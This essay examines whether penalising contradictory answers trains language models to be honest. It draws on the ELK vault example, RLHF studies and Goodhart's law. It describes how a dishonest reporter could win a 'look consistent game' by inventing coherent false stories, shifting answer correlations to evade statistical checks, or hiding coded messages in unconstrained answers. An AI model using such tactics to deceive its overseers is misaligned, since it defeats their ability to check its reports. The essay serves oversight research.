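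Much of this disagreement depends on how tightly the checks connect the questions. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions about tone, and no check connects any of them. A model can answer any number of them falsely without being flagged, so any degree of inaccuracy can pass, as Uesato expected. If the checks instead connect all 100 so tightly that any one answer determines the rest, only two sets of answers can pass, one entirely true and the other entirely false, and one verified answer would show which is true. This is close to Christiano's isolated points. Real questions probably lie between these extremes, and neither participant had measurements to show where.

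Uesato and Christiano also disagreed about the existing evidence. Uesato gave plausibility training less than a 1% chance of working without help from the verified categories. He thought researchers had in effect already tried it, for example by training models to write summaries for less careful raters. Christiano answered that careless raters are also careless about coherence, and that nobody had asked several questions about a text and checked whether the answers agreed. He proposed adding checks until the answers looked coherent however a person investigated them, and he thought honesty would then become much more plausible. Uesato agreed that nobody had "really tried", but he remained pessimistic because many half-hearted attempts had failed.

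Later work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers people rate highly, mostly went as Uesato would have predicted. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), this training raised human approval by 14.3% on programming tasks and by 6.0% and 9.4% in two question-answering setups, while correctness barely rose. On programming, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, and that on political questions it increased weasel words by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by about 6.1%. But Christiano's reply still applies to both results, because people can approve of an answer that contradicts the model's other answers.

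Another commenter doubted that the French experiment would give a clear result. Training on correct answers about tone also teaches a model what people mean by "tone", so it should do somewhat better than training for coherence in any case. The commenter asked what to conclude if one model gave coherent wrong answers 10% of the time and the other 17%. Christiano said he would tentatively read that as a negative result, but he was more interested in whether the gap would shrink as the checks became stricter and the models larger.

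### Consistency compared with answers built from verified parts

Part of the exchange concerned amplification, a method that answers a hard question by combining the answers to easier sub-questions. If the sub-answers are right and the steps that combine them are sound, the final answer is right. Christiano thought a consistency check could give much the same guarantee. If the sub-answers are right and determine the final answer, only the right final answer is consistent with them, so any answer that passes the check is right.

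Uesato first responded that conflict with a known fact is evidence against a claim about tone, but a claim that fits the fact may still be wrong. Amplification requires more than this fit, because the sub-answers have to justify the conclusion. After Christiano restated his condition, Uesato agreed with the logic but thought the condition would rarely hold, because the sub-answers usually leave several final answers open and other sub-questions remain unasked.

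The coding agent from the earlier example illustrates both positions. If the developers have verified that the tests cover the bug and pass, the only consistent answer is that the bug is fixed, and the contradiction check works as well as amplification. If the tests don't cover the bug, amplification can't produce an answer, but a model trained with a contradiction penalty can say "fixed" or "not fixed" without being penalized.

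Christiano himself pointed out another weakness of consistency checks. Consistency training may change the sub-answers to fit the conclusion, while amplification does the reverse. Suppose the agent says that it fixed the bug, that the tests cover the bug and that the tests fail. It can remove the contradiction by admitting that the bug remains or by falsely claiming that the tests pass, and only verification rules out the false claim. Christiano wasn't sure how much this difference mattered in the end, and the two left the question unresolved.

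### How true answers can draw flags

The first premise covers only sound checks. An overseer with a false belief can flag true answers, as in the mushroom example, even if the belief is reasonable. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted from the known planets. An overseer who reasonably believed that astronomers had found all the large planets would have flagged a true report of Uranus's position as inconsistent with a true account of gravity. The cause was Neptune, which astronomers inferred from these irregularities and Johann Galle first observed in 1846. Friedl and colleagues use Neptune as an example of a fact hidden from almost everyone until somebody had the right instrument.

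A defender could say that a model that knew about Neptune would mention it. That might work if the overseer asked for an explanation and was willing to believe it. But under the penalty, the model answers each question in a separate context, and an overseer confident in its list of planets may count Neptune as another error.

Random mistakes by the overseer would do limited damage because a model could not learn to exploit them, but mistakes with a pattern are worse. Friedl and colleagues proved that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that earns the highest possible reward in all conditions will give the evaluator's best guess, even where the agent believes something else. Their evaluator scores single answers, but the same reasoning applies to flags. If an overseer predictably flags a true answer, telling the truth no longer earns the highest reward.

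### What a false story costs

The claim that lying is penalized more heavily as checks accumulate rests on simple arithmetic. Five answers form 10 pairs, and 50 answers form 1,225. Suppose a model invents each false answer separately, so that any two have a 1% chance of contradicting each other. Five false answers then draw 0.1 flags on average, and 50 draw about 12. If each flag deducts half a point, the 50 false answers lose about 6 points, while true answers lose none if every check is sound.

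The penalty for true answers grows in the same way once the overseer makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 0.2% of true pairs, 50 true answers lose about 1.2 points. They still lose far fewer points than careless inventions, but a false story that matches the overseer's opinions loses none. More checks widen both gaps, which strengthens the incentive to tell the truth rather than invent carelessly, but also the incentive to match the overseer's opinions rather than tell the truth.

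False stories can also be simple. Instead of inventing a separate answer to each question about its work, the coding agent can answer as if the bug were fixed, using what it knows about how working programs behave. It would say that the program no longer crashes and is ready for release. Each new question takes a little more reasoning, as it would for an honest agent, but the agent only has to make up the claim that the bug is fixed. The number of checks therefore hardly matters to this policy, though verifying an answer can still expose it.

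A defender of this argument can still reply that pretending takes extra work. The agent has to track the actual state of the program to do its job. An honest agent can report that state directly, while a dishonest one must also work out what would be true if the bug were fixed. This is a reason to think honesty is simpler, and it corresponds to the top row of Christiano's grid, where the model already uses the knowledge for other purposes. But the extra work could amount to one additional assumption, that the bug is fixed, and more checks would not necessarily increase it.

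The claim that the model can't foresee the checks also becomes weaker as the model improves. An overseer that is itself a language model will tend to keep asking about rewordings, negations, consequences and reasons, and a capable model could learn to predict these checks over thousands of training examples. It may not even need to predict them. Christiano wanted answers that would remain coherent under checks the model had never seen, and a model that can do this honestly might also be able to do it while telling a false story.

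Research on debate offers some evidence about whether refuting a falsehood is easier than defending it. In debate, two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The hope, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe it in *FindTheFlaws*, is that false claims are reliably harder to make than to refute, which would give the honest debater the advantage. In the early experiments they review, judges reached the right answer more often after a debate than after hearing from one system that researchers had randomly assigned to the right or wrong side. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more capable, though Recchia and colleagues warn that this trend may break down on harder questions. They add that most of these studies recorded whether the judge chose the right answer, but far fewer checked whether anyone had found the real flaw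 in the wrong one.

They also describe a case in which the truth is harder to defend. Suppose a debater has to name the most likely next word in an unfinished document. It may favour the right word because of many small patterns that it can't describe, while a less likely word has a neat explanation. Debate could then reward the less likely word because it is easier to defend. A contradiction penalty could have the same effect when the overseer asks for reasons, because a correct answer that the model explains clumsily may draw more flags than a wrong answer that it explains neatly.

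Even when a false story is easy to refute, a contradiction penalty takes less advantage of that than debate does. A debater is rewarded for exposing the other side and can aim its arguments at the weakest part of a false story. An overseer has nothing to flag as long as the model's answers agree. Developers could reduce this disadvantage by training the overseer to find contradictions and letting it ask follow-up questions after reading the answers.

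### Which policy training finds

"Easier" can mean that a policy earns more reward, or that training reaches it more readily when the rewards are equal. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied the first meaning. One of their tasks was to say whether a Python function was correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the function failed, and earned a reward r if a program confirmed the failure. A model that answered "correct" earned a reward b without any check. On a buggy function, a model could therefore bluff by answering "correct" and be certain of b, while an honest attempt earned r only if the model found a working counterexample, which it did with probability p.

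Honesty earns a higher average reward than dishonesty when pr is greater than b. One of the coding models found a valid counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts before training, so p was 0.735 and r had to be more than about 1.36 times b for honesty to earn more. Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven combinations of models and tasks, including logic problems and school mathematics. Honesty did not collapse in any run where pr exceeded b. They defined a collapse as giving honest verdicts on at most 20% of the relevant items.

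Below that threshold, the result depended partly on whether the model could improve quickly enough. One experiment compared the normal reward, which used real checking, with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the model's original success rate. In nine matched pairs of runs, every lottery run collapsed. Five of the nine runs with the normal reward stayed honest or recovered, because practice made the model's attempts more successful and honesty began to earn more reward than bluffing before bluffing had replaced it.

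These experiments involved no contradiction penalty, but they support the premise that training moves towards the policy that gets more reward, and they show how this can work against honesty. To give the true answer, a model often has to solve a problem and may fail, while bluffing with "all is well" takes no effort. A contradiction penalty helps only if it outweighs the advantage the model gets from bluffing. The training did not erase the distinction between right and wrong answers. In ten collapsed models on one of the logic tasks, a probe fitted before training could still tell a random true case from a random false one 92% to 99% of the time.

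When the true and false stories earn the same reward, the starting model matters more. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes the optimistic case mathematically. It measures the coherence of a set of answers by the probability the pretrained model gives them together, and treats more probable sets as having shorter descriptions. If the model gives the true set a probability of 1 in 8 and a false set 1 in 64, the true set takes 3 bits to describe and the false one 6, so a preference for short descriptions favours the truth. The paper proves that self-improvement by optimizing coherence succeeds when the pretrained model approximates the process that generated the data well.

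Experiments support this argument on questions that models already understand well. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm in which a model labels a set of questions, a procedure resolves the contradictions, and the model trains on some of the labels before revising the others. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, this approach and several related ones have performed as well as training on correct labels. But the theorem's condition is least likely to hold on the questions that motivate the contradiction penalty, about which people have written little that is true. If a popular misconception is the more probable set of answers, the same preference for short descriptions selects the misconception. The probes that Farquhar and colleagues trained had a similar problem when they picked out "Banana" because it was more prominent than the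 truth.

### Whether honesty carries over from verified questions

No published experiment appears to have carried out Christiano's full proposal, which is to reward accurate answers in some categories and only consistency in another, then have experts grade the answers in that category. Several have tested whether truthfulness spreads from one set of questions to another. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) found that models trained on truthful answers to questions from the TruthfulQA test became more truthful on topics outside the training set. The paper's explanation is that models learn from their training text to represent truthful and untruthful kinds of speaker, and that the extra training makes them answer as the truthful kind. If so, a model could extend honesty to a new subject without learning the right answers there one by one.

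*TruthRL* (2025) found a similar effect with reinforcement learning. Its preferred reward treats "I don't know" as neutral. A model trained with this reward on one set of factual questions also did well on three sets it had not trained on, and made up fewer answers to school mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues ran tests on models that lie and found that training on general examples against deception was among the best methods they tried.

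These results make the premise about verified questions more credible than it was in 2021. They fall short of Christiano's test because the reward didn't judge any one kind of question by consistency alone. They also don't show whether a model has learned to say what it believes or what a well-informed grader would accept, since both kinds of model give the same answers wherever the grader is right.

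Friedl and colleagues proved that this ambiguity can remain even when feedback is perfect. Suppose an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favour any agent over others that perform equally well in training, it may produce one that gives the evaluator's best guess instead of its own. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. It doesn't refute the argument that truth is easier, because that argument assumes training does favour some of these agents over others. But it does mean that defenders of the argument need evidence about which agents training favours, which good scores on verified questions can't provide.

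Bottman and Oblomkov's runs offer a little of this evidence, and it is mixed. In their harder logic task, they first trained a model with a reward given only for valid proofs, then switched to a reward that had reduced the original model's honest verdicts to between 4% and 15%. In all three runs, at least 67% of the verdicts from the model with the earlier training stayed honest, partly because it had become better at the task, so honest attempts earned the reward more often.

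They also trained a coding model on buggy programs alone. After 10 steps it caught 92% of the bugs. By step 30 it was also calling every correct program buggy, although before the training it had recognized 80% of them as correct. The model had carried its habit of answering "buggy" over to programs where that answer was false.

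## The human simulator and the game of looking consistent

The mistake of the model that learned to call all code buggy was easy to find because a program could check every verdict. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered what a model might learn to say when nobody can check its answers. They examined a penalty for inconsistent answers as one remedy and described in detail how a dishonest system might escape the penalty.

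### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with many sensors and machines. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the machines, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that predicts what the camera will show next, given the current view and a possible sequence of actions. The system searches many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

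Some action sequences produce a good video by altering the camera feed or by swapping the diamond for a fake. The actions are too complicated for people to follow, and the video shows nothing wrong. But the predictor could hardly have predicted the video correctly without representing the tampering in some form, and the problem is to extract that information.

Developers could add a reporter, a part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They can reward correct answers only when they know the answers themselves. So they might train the reporter while a weak AI operates the vault, because people will notice its clumsy attempts at tampering. They would then hope that the reporter stays honest when a stronger AI takes over.

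Two different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, while people want to know whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and picks the description that fits. A human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

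| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The robber hangs a photograph in front of the camera, but it slips | A crooked photograph | No | No |
| The robber alters the feed perfectly and takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes |

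The two reporters give the same answers and get the same score in the first three cases, which trainers can recognize. If the trainers mistake a perfect theft for a successful defence and reward "yes", the human simulator scores higher.

A preference for simple reporters may not favour honesty. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but that model has a fixed size, while honest translation may become more complicated as the predictor grows and its concepts move further from human ones. Rewarding speed has a similar problem. Suppose a robber first alters the feed so that it will always show the diamond, and only later decides whether to steal it. Once the robber controls the feed, a reporter can already tell that people will believe the diamond is safe. To find out whether it really is safe, the reporter would have to follow the predictor's calculation further.

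Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy if they find even one case, however unlikely, in which it fails, because they want methods that keep working as AI systems become much more capable. Their counterexamples therefore show that failures are possible but give little indication of how often they would happen.

### Comparing answers across situations

The vault's trainers could also run the predictor on many situations and compare the reporter's answers. Suppose two situations involve nearly the same actions and produce nearly the same video, but the tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter describes tampering in that one and denies it in the other, it may be a human simulator, since it reports tampering exactly when a person could detect it.

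This kind of comparison is hard for a simulator because the simulator treats each situation separately, giving the most convincing answer to each without making it fit the others. If the trainers choose the situations at random, the number of combinations the simulator may have to prepare for grows exponentially. Christiano and colleagues thought that answering honestly might then take the least computation. The argument that truth is the easiest way to stay consistent rests on this hope.

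They compare this to a result about interrogation in the theory of computation, in which a powerful but untrustworthy prover tries to convince a weak verifier of a claim. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply to each question. Two provers who can't communicate must keep their stories consistent without knowing what the verifier asked the other, and in general they can't work out how to do this even in exponential time. Honesty is therefore the best policy for a much broader class of claims than with a single prover. A model that answers related questions in separate contexts is in a similar position to the two provers. However, the result concerns mathematical claims, for which the verifier can design questions that expose any false story. Such questions may not exist for a claim about whether a diamond has been stolen.

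### A correlation that exposes the simulator

An appendix gives a numerical example of one check. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault prevents it. Across the plans under consideration, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of altering the feed so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore appears safe about 2% of the time.

Some plans share an innocent-looking feature, X, such as repeated access to one location in the computer's memory. X can corrupt nearby memory and help alter the feed. The predictor represents this mechanism and gives tampering a probability of 49% when X is present. People can notice X but don't know what it does, so they still put the probability of tampering at 1%. The vault's chance of stopping the robber stays at 1%. With X present, the diamond therefore appears safe in about 50% of the predicted videos, while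 people would expect it to appear safe in 2%.

Given a video in which the diamond appears safe, the human simulator reasons as a person would. A person would think it equally likely that the vault stopped the robber or that the feed is false, so the simulator reports each about half the time. It rarely reports both, because either one is enough to explain the video. The direct translator instead reports the probabilities that the predictor has computed.

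| Share of all plans with X | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Reports tampering | 25% | 49% |
| Reports that the diamond is safe | 25% | 1% |
| Reports both | 0.25% | 0.49% |
| Would report both if the two were unrelated | 6% | 0.49% |

The simulator reports both about 25 times less often than it would if the two were unrelated. Christiano and colleagues give the simulator's third figure as 0.5%, but that is the share among plans in which the diamond appears safe. Half the plans with X meet that condition, so the figure for all plans with X is 0.25%, and the correlation is slightly stronger than they stated.

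The general rule is easy to derive. Let a be the predictor's probability that the diamond appears safe when X is present, and h the human's. Let t and s be the human's probabilities for tampering and for a successful defence, which the human regards as independent. The simulator reports tampering with probability ta/h, safety with probability sa/h, and both with probability tsa/h. The covariance, which measures how far the two reports go together, is

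tsa/h − (ta/h)(sa/h) = ts(a/h)(1 − a/h)

This is zero when people are right about how often the diamond appears safe, negative when they underestimate it, and positive when they overestimate it. In the example, a/h is about 25, and the covariance is about −0.06. For the direct translator it is zero.

Trainers can use this check without understanding X. Across many situations, they ask the reporter about X, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it appears safe. They then find out whether they had under- or overestimated how often the diamond appears safe, and penalize the correlation they would expect from a simulator. They also have to allow for real connections. If the vault has the resources to fight the robber or alter the feed, but not both, the direct translator's answers will also be negatively correlated, though less strongly than the simulator's.

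An overseer that only looks for contradictory pairs would miss all this. "The diamond is safe and nobody tampered with the feed" is a coherent report, and so is "somebody tampered with the feed and the diamond is gone". The pattern shows up only in how often the model gives each report across many situations.

### How a reporter could pass the checks

Once trainers penalize that correlation, a reporter that imitates people one video at a time loses reward. But any reporter that looks consistent under the checks people can apply avoids the penalty, whether or not it is honest. Christiano and colleagues call this the "look consistent game". They ask whether a dishonest reporter can win it, and whether winning takes less computation than answering honestly.

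They suspect that a winning strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to establish the truth. People choosing between several consistent accounts also rely on assumptions, such as that a simple model that has worked in the past will keep working.

For the check on X, their cheating reporter starts with the human simulator's answers. It looks for places where the trainers will expect a telltale correlation, then shifts its answers in the opposite direction without changing what it says about the video. In one especially simple shift, whenever X is present and the diamond appears safe, the reporter could say that the vault stopped the robber in 99% of cases and that tampering occurred in 2%, with both in 1%. Over all plans with X, it would then report safety 49% of the time, tampering 1% of the time and both 0.49% of the time.

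These are the direct translator's figures with safety and tampering swapped, and the correlation is again zero. The reporter has in effect invented the story that X helps the vault defend the diamond. People know only that X makes the diamond appear safe more often, which fits the invented story as well as it fits the truth. The probes trained only for consistency had the same symmetry between truth and falsehood.

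A cheating reporter can score better than an honest one. It can push the correlations past zero in whichever direction the trainers reward, while the direct translator must report what the predictor represents. Christiano and colleagues want a check that gives direct translation the best possible score, but they expect this to be hard because human expectations contain systematic errors. In the example, people expect tampering in 1% of the plans with X, while the honest reporter reports 49%.

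To cheat, the reporter must know which way to shift its answers. It could find out by running the predictor on many plans with X and comparing the results with what people would expect. If the predictor were enormous, this would take a lot of computation, which could make honesty the better policy.

Christiano and colleagues answer that a model much smaller than the predictor might reveal the same human mistake. In the memory example, the smaller model might represent the fact that repeated access can corrupt nearby memory without representing the physics of transistors. They imagine a human model of size N, an intermediate model of size 2N and a predictor of size 10¹²N. If the computation needed to run a model is proportional to its size, one run of the predictor takes 500,000 times as much computation as a million runs of the intermediate model. Direct translation may have to read a large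 part of the predictor's state for every answer.

This reply works only if the intermediate model exists, it corrects the mistakes that the checks test, and training finds it. Some human mistakes may show up only at the predictor's full level of detail. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check would give direct translation a large computational advantage.

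They also saw value in a partial success, where the best-scoring reporter is dishonest but the checks are demanding enough that it has to learn direct translation as a step in its calculations. They considered it plausible that they could improve their penalties this far, but put the chance below 50%. If they succeeded, developers could try to extract the translation step and discard the rest.

### What the prize proposals added

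The Alignment Research Center, which posed the vault problem, offered prizes for better methods in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Several of the proposals relied on consistency.

One group would reward a reporter for answers that help a second AI, for example in reconstructing the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could get this reward by encoding information in its choice of words or in its answers to questions nobody can check. Twenty yes-or-no answers can encode any one of about a million messages. Many entrants therefore added consistency constraints, so that the reporter could not choose each answer independently. If the constraints let one answer determine the other 19, the 20 answers together could encode only two messages.

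The Alignment Research Center thought that such constraints could make a hidden code much harder to compute. It still found a counterexample, because a reporter can put its code into details that the constraints leave open. An extreme example is what is happening on the dark side of the moon, which affects no other answer. Trainers can leave out plainly irrelevant questions, but where people can't rule out tampering, whether it occurred is itself an open detail. The constraints did make dishonesty harder, since the organization regarded this as a substantially more pessimistic assumption than its earlier ones. It gave prizes to proposals that only such an assumption could defeat.

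Other entrants proposed training several reporters on different data or from different random starting points, and keeping those that agree. The Alignment Research Center replied that this can help only if some of the reporters are already direct translators. If training favours human simulators, they will usually agree with one another, so selecting for agreement will favour them most. Suppose nine simulators and one direct translator report on a perfect theft. The simulators report that the diamond is safe, the translator reports that it is gone, and the selection discards the only honest reporter.

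Christiano and colleagues would treat the same disagreement in the opposite way. If they had to manage a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many different reporters and distrust a plan if even one reported tampering, because imitating people gives a reporter no reason to raise an alarm that people wouldn't. This approach would stop working if training rewarded alarming answers for their own sake. They would also train some reporters under the strongest consistency checks available, so they see such checks as one useful safeguard among several.

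A contradiction penalty on its own tends to remove a lone warning. Suppose a model says in four contexts that the diamond is safe and in a fifth that it is gone. The overseer flags four contradictory pairs. If the model changes the fifth answer, all four flags disappear. If it instead corrects one of the other four, three answers contradict two and the number of flags rises to six.

### True under the wrong dictionary

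A reporter could also translate faithfully and still mislead people. To answer questions, it needs a kind of dictionary that links words such as "diamond" to parts of the predictor. The trainers see only its answers, not the dictionary. Suppose the dictionary links "diamond" to whatever looks like a diamond on camera. Then "The diamond is on the pedestal" correctly translates the predictor's state as long as the camera shows a diamond there, even after the robber has taken the real one.

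Logicians call a sentence true under an interpretation if it is true when its words have the meanings the interpretation assigns. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that the sentences in any set in first-order logic, the standard formal system, are all true under some single interpretation as long as no contradiction follows from them. An overseer that finds no contradictions has therefore shown at most that the answers would be true if their words had suitable meanings, which may not be the meanings the trainers intend.

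The theorem is weaker than it sounds when applied to a real reporter. The interpretation it guarantees can use any collection of objects, such as the natural numbers, and a particular neural network may have no parts that fit. A dictionary that depends on coincidences will also tend to fail as trainers ask about new situations. But a reporter could avoid both problems by predicting what people would say and then constructing a dictionary that makes those statements true, which is another form of human simulation.

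The natural remedy is to look at how the predictor represents the world instead of collecting more answers. Christiano and colleagues considered it one of their most promising approaches to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator's answers agree because the predictor's internal parts are related in the right way, while a simulator's agree because it searches for a consistent story. They could not yet say precisely what counts as a reason. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up from the Alignment Research Center, uses the same vault example and also tries to separate predictions in which the diamond stays in the vault from those in which it only appears to.

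### An AI overseer as the judge

When a model is trained with a contradiction penalty, its knowledge corresponds to the predictor, its answers to the reporter, and the overseer to the human judge. The counterpart of the human simulator is a model that answers with what the overseer would conclude from its available evidence. With the coding agent that failed to fix its bug, the overseer might see a list of passed tests and conclude that the bug is fixed.

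Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a similar language model that works out what its questioner is most likely to believe. When asked for a superintelligent insight, it blames all problems on the group the questioner already dislikes.

A model has less incentive to match its overseer's beliefs under a pure contradiction penalty than in the vault, where the reporter learns from human labels what people believe about each case. A flag shows only that the overseer thinks two of the model's answers clash. An overseer that flagged only real contradictions would reward every coherent story equally, including stories it would never believe. The extra reward for telling the overseer what it expects comes either from the overseer's mistakes about what counts as a contradiction, as with the white-gilled mushrooms, or from a task score that depends on its opinions.

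#### A better-informed judge

An AI overseer may know and notice more than a person, and Christiano and colleagues allow for this. They imagine 100 software weaknesses in the vault's camera. A human attacker exploits number 9, while a human observer happens to think of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. If the attacker labels the training data, a reporter that imitates this observer gives a wrong answer and loses reward. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all 100 does as well as a direct translator. That reporter would still miss an attack that depended on a fact about transistors unknown to people.

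AI assistants could extend human knowledge to include such facts, but an even more capable system might exploit others. The Alignment Research Center explains that its human simulator stands for a model of the best judge that repeated rounds of AI assistance could produce. It concedes that this simulator might be too slow or complex for training to favour, or might be right about everything, but says that showing either would require a new argument.

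If the overseer is a copy of the model in training, the two have much the same knowledge of the world but different evidence. An agent that has spent hours editing files has information that an overseer reading a few short answers lacks. A copy may also be unusually easy to simulate, because the model can use its own reasoning to predict the copy's conclusions.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to use a model's ability to adapt to its judge. During training, they tell the model what kind of evaluator will score it, and afterwards they describe a better one. In one small experiment, a language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. The researchers then described an evaluator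 with no suggestibility, which the model had not encountered in training. Accuracy averaged 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for models trained without descriptions, although in three of the nine runs the model never learned to stop agreeing with the user.

In that experiment, the ideal judge's verdict was correct arithmetic, which the model could do. The Alignment Research Center had considered related proposals, in which developers train a model on a series of increasingly careful judges and hope that it generalizes to the truth. The center warned that the model might instead learn to imitate a judge somewhat better than any in the series, and repeat that judge's mistakes.

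#### One network for knowing and answering

In the vault example, the reporter is added to a predictor whose concepts may be alien to people. A language model answers with the same network that holds its knowledge, and it learned many of its concepts from human writing. If it already reasons about its work in terms of bugs and tests, it may need almost no translation to say that a bug remains. Language models may therefore present fewer of the vault's worst cases for honesty, in which translating takes more work than imitating a human. Christiano and colleagues thought such models might mostly use human concepts, but that some of their thinking might also be quite alien and become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities.

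The same network probably also represents what other people believe, as Farquhar and colleagues argued about probes, and that makes imitation easier too. A 2021 forum post, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, compares an honest policy with a mimicking one when both use the same world model. The honest policy has to connect words with the facts they describe, while the mimic only has to look up how a person would respond. According to the post, it is very plausible that the honest policy can make up this disadvantage by reusing the world model's information about people and their language. Even then, it would only match the mimic. If the world model also represents people's mistakes, the simplest way to reuse what it contains about their language may be to copy those mistakes too.

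The post also describes a case in which a consistency requirement helps the mimic. It analyses a training rule by Christiano that counts a model as simpler if part of it follows from a condition the model meets. The rule should make honest answering count as simpler, because the condition supplies much of the information about language that honesty requires. But a mimic can use the condition "my picture of the world is consistent" to make its world model count as simpler instead, and go on predicting human answers. The post suggests a possible fix but could not show that it works.

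Training knowledge and answers together adds another risk. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* quotes Christiano's observation that training might achieve consistency by making the model's world so simple that every question has a simple answer. He proposed holding part of the model fixed while the consistency test adjusts the rest. Reinforcement learning with a contradiction penalty usually has no such protection, so it could change what the model believes as well as what it reports. A coding agent might stop distinguishing between passing the tests and fixing the bug. Its answers would then be honest, but it would have lost the knowledge the developers wanted to learn about.

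#### Learning from mostly sincere text

People who write about software or diamonds are usually trying to say what they believe, so a language model begins reinforcement learning having seen many examples of sincere description. That could matter a great deal if honest habits persist. The Alignment Research Center considered a proposal that relies on this persistence, in which developers train a sequence of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. If the first reporter is honest and each step is small, updating it may always be easier than replacing it with a human simulator. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest.

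The counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, fundamentally different way of modelling the world. An honest reporter would need a new translator for this second model, and a human simulator might be easier to add. The reporter would then be honest about some of the predictor's knowledge and answer as a person would about the rest. Similarly, a coding agent might honestly describe what it learned from human text but give conventional answers about what it found by trial and error, such as which changes make the tests pass without fixing anything. No experiment described so far has tested for this split.

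Sincere text is also limited by what its writers know. On a question nobody has been able to answer, a model that continues the pattern of its training text may say what a sincere but uninformed person would say, which is what a human simulator does. The difference from honest reporting would sometimes be visible, because an uninformed person often says "I don't know" where a model with the relevant knowledge could be confident. It would not be visible in the vault, because anyone watching the altered feed would feel sure that the diamond was safe.

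There is some evidence that models can do better than their judges. Harris and colleagues point to experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's errors but copied others. It may have avoided some because the correct rule was simpler to learn than the rule with the errors included. The researchers expect models to copy errors when a simple but undesirable habit, such as agreeing with the user, earns much of the reward. An overseer's mistakes would likewise be most dangerous when a model can avoid most of its flags by adopting one simple false assumption.

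## How optimizing against the flags can part them from honesty

Before anyone trains on it, a low flag count can be a fair sign of honesty, because a model that reports stable beliefs will contradict itself less often than one that invents its answers one at a time. Training can break this connection. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people optimize the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and all four can affect contradiction flags.

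### Goodhart's law and the flag count

Any score is partly luck. Suppose that half of the variation in flag counts between batches of answers comes from honesty and half from random mistakes by the overseer. If both parts follow a bell curve, then when a batch gets two fewer flags than average, we should expect greater honesty to account for only one flag of that difference. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. It does limited harm, because selecting for fewer flags still selects for honesty, though by less than the score suggests.

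In the extremal variant, a connection that holds over the usual range stops holding outside it. Developers might find that models with 5 flags per 100 pairs of answers are more honest than models with 20. They could infer little from this about a model with no flags, which might have avoided them by giving every question the same noncommittal reply.

The causal variant occurs when people change a measure without changing what normally moves it. Honesty makes a model's answers agree, but training can make them agree without making the model honest, just as holding a match to a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room.

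In the adversarial variant, an agent can use the measure for its own ends. If a coding agent earns more reward for reporting that its work is finished, it gains from any such report, true or false, that the overseer doesn't flag. The agent doesn't have to plan this, because training can reinforce false reports that the overseer misses.

A coding agent that contradicts itself about a bug it failed to fix could avoid flags by always admitting that the bug remains, always claiming to have fixed it, or always saying that the fix may need further review. But if the overseer wrongly assumes that passing tests prove a bug is fixed, it will flag the agent for admitting that the bug remains while truthfully reporting that the tests pass.

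### When a falsehood pays

A simple model shows which of these changes training would favour. Suppose an unflagged honest answer earns 0 and an unflagged convenient falsehood earns b more, perhaps because raters like good news. Any flagged answer earns −c. The overseer flags falsehoods with probability p and honest answers with probability q.

A falsehood then earns (1 − p)b − pc on average, and an honest answer earns −qc. The falsehood pays when

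(1 − p)b > (p − q)c

Let b = 1, c = 4 and q = 0.1. If the overseer flags 60% of falsehoods (p = 0.6), the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 2, so the model gets more reward for honesty. If it flags 25%, the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 0.6, so the model gets more reward for the falsehood. The two sides are equal when p = 0.28.

Developers could respond by raising the penalty, c. Honest answers earn more reward than dishonest ones once c exceeds (1 − p)b/(p − q), but this threshold grows without limit as p approaches q.

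| Share of falsehoods flagged (p) | Penalty needed for honesty to earn more | Average loss per honest answer at that penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 15% | 17 | 1.7 |
| 11% | 89 | 8.9 |
| 10% | No penalty is enough | |

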